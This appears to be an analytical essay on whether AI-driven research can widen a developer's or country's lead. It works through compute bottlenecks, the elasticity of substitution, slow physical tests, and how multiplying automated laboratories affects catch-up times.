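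In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough calculation for current research, in which people still do much of the work. Making algorithms 10% more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 0.6 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration with no extra computing power, those 0.6 points must make research about 10% more productive, or about 15% per point. Since coding agents appeared, each point has made research only around 9% more productive. Each improvement has therefore led to a further one about 60% as large, though Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising recently.

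The 9% comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which are weak evidence. The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI brings in. Developers are already spending that money on more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic effects to work more slowly.

Experiments already use most of the chips that developers devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Whether a larger AI workforce could make do with the same chips depends on how well researchers can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers and compute are equally important at the start, and the number of researchers grows by a factor of N while compute stays the same, research output grows by a factor of

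[½ + ½N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

For a hundred times as many researchers, this gives:

| σ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

When σ is 0.5, output can at most double, no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies. In their basic model, researchers and compute were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, their estimate of σ was close to zero. So the same data support either an explosion or almost no acceleration, depending on whether small experiments are informative enough.

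Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. But some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question open because it models the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments.

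*TasteVal* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 more opportunity to think about its experiments. The model then used compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all. Even if the central estimate is right, a developer would want to pay for the extra thinking mainly when it couldn't get more chips.

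If chips are the main limit on progress, AIs that are good at research don't give the leader much of an advantage once the follower has some too. The developer with more chips can run more experiments, so the lead depends on who can buy or make more chips.

Training time also limits how fast a lead can grow. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each new generation needed a three-month run, a leader could produce at most four generations a year, and a follower three months behind would be one generation behind. Developers can shorten the wait by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

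### What slow physical tests do to each model

Digital experiments become cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, but an experiment on a crop still has to wait a season for it to grow. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people might not speed up technology much, because it would have to wait for experiments, regulators and supply chains for special materials.

In Kokotajlo's argument, a short lead is valuable because progress is fast, and slow tests reduce that pace. If results in some field take three years to double, a four-month lead puts a developer only about 8% ahead. To match the thirty-year lead that he considered decisive, a developer would then still have to be many years ahead.

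In Gan's model, slow tests reduce the leader's speed, v, and the follower's own research, a. Whether they also reduce diffusion, δ, depends on how much testing a copier has to do. Starting from the same example, halving some of the speeds gives:

| What slow tests halve | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' research | 6 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| Both sides' research and diffusion | 12 points | 12 months | 24 months |
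| Only the follower's research and diffusion | 27 points | 13.5 months | 35 months |

If copiers can skip the tests, the leader's capability gap shrinks by half. If they must repeat tests in proportion, the gap stays the same but everything takes twice as long, which gives the leader more time. Most real cases probably fall in between, since a copier usually needs some tests but fewer than the discoverer did. Slow tests widen the gap only if they slow the follower more than the leader, as they would if the leader had much better laboratories.

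In Sytsma's model, slow tests would mainly reduce β, because the leader would learn less each year from using its AI. If they halved β, ρ, m and n alike, both sides of the inequality would fall to a quarter of their former values, and the gap would still widen, but half as fast. If only β fell, diffusion could overtake the leader's learning. In the flywheel example, this would require β to fall from 0.9 to below 0.044, so with a strong flywheel the gap could keep widening even if tests were much slower.

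The self-widening technology gap, which caused 96% of the hundredfold gaps, seems much less likely in fields with slow tests. It occurs only if better AI keeps raising the leader's percentage rate of improvement. Better judgment would help the leader avoid useless tests, though perhaps only up to a limit like the one Luuk calculated. Beyond that limit, better reasoning would add little until someone found a faster test.

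### A lead in laboratories

A leader could avoid some of this delay by running many more tests at once. It might use its AI to design robots, and the robots to build laboratories and more robots. Suppose the leader starts with twice as many automated laboratories as its rival and doubles them every six months, while the rival doubles its own every year. After three years, the leader has sixteen times as many as the rival.

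This kind of lead lasts better than a lead in ideas. If the rival then copied the robots and expanded at the same rate, the ratio would stop growing but stay at sixteen to one, because copying a design doesn't provide the laboratories that the leader has already built.

More laboratories can make a slow field behave like a fast one. In the earlier model of tests and leaks, a test takes a month and has a 5% chance of success, so one laboratory needs 20 months on average for each advance. Sixteen laboratories testing different ideas at the same time need only

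1 / (1 − 0.95¹⁶) ≈ 1.8 months

A follower with one laboratory needs four months to copy an advance, because each of its tests has a 25% chance of success. The leader makes more than two advances in that time, so the follower falls further behind with each advance it copies. The lead now keeps growing even if every result leaks immediately.

The follower could stop the lead from growing with far fewer than sixteen laboratories. With three, it would need about 1.7 months for each copy, just fast enough to keep up. In general, if a copier's tests are five times as likely to succeed, it needs roughly a fifth of the leader's capacity to keep up. A lead in laboratories therefore grows without limit only if the leader's advantage in capacity is larger than the copier's advantage in knowing what works.

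The calculation assumes that the ideas are independent and that the leader has plenty of them. But some tests must be done in sequence. A project that needs nine month-long tests in a row takes nine months even with a thousand laboratories. Extra laboratories would help most in a field such as materials science, where there are thousands of candidates to try, and least where each result determines the next experiment.

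Sytsma's model suggests that reinvestment alone would usually be slow to widen a lead. The model covers hardware, meaning chips, data centres and energy, but the same equations could describe laboratories that a richer country builds faster. In the "stable gap" example, the gap starts to widen if a lead in hardware would take more than about six years to halve by itself. Sytsma estimates from construction times for chip factories and data centres that this halving would take about two to seven years. Even at seven years, the gap would take almost sixty years to double. Robots that build more robots could make the gap grow much faster, because the leader would no longer have to wait for higher income to pay for each expansion.

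However, the leader in AI might not start with the better laboratories. A country with weaker AI but more factories, technicians and instruments could start ahead in physical testing, and would need only AI good enough to use that advantage.

A leader that controls the supply of essential instruments could prevent this without building more itself. The Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China has slowed Chinese chipmakers. But copying requires only a fifth of the leader's capacity, so the leader would have to keep the follower below that level. The follower would also have a strong incentive to make the instruments itself, even at a loss.
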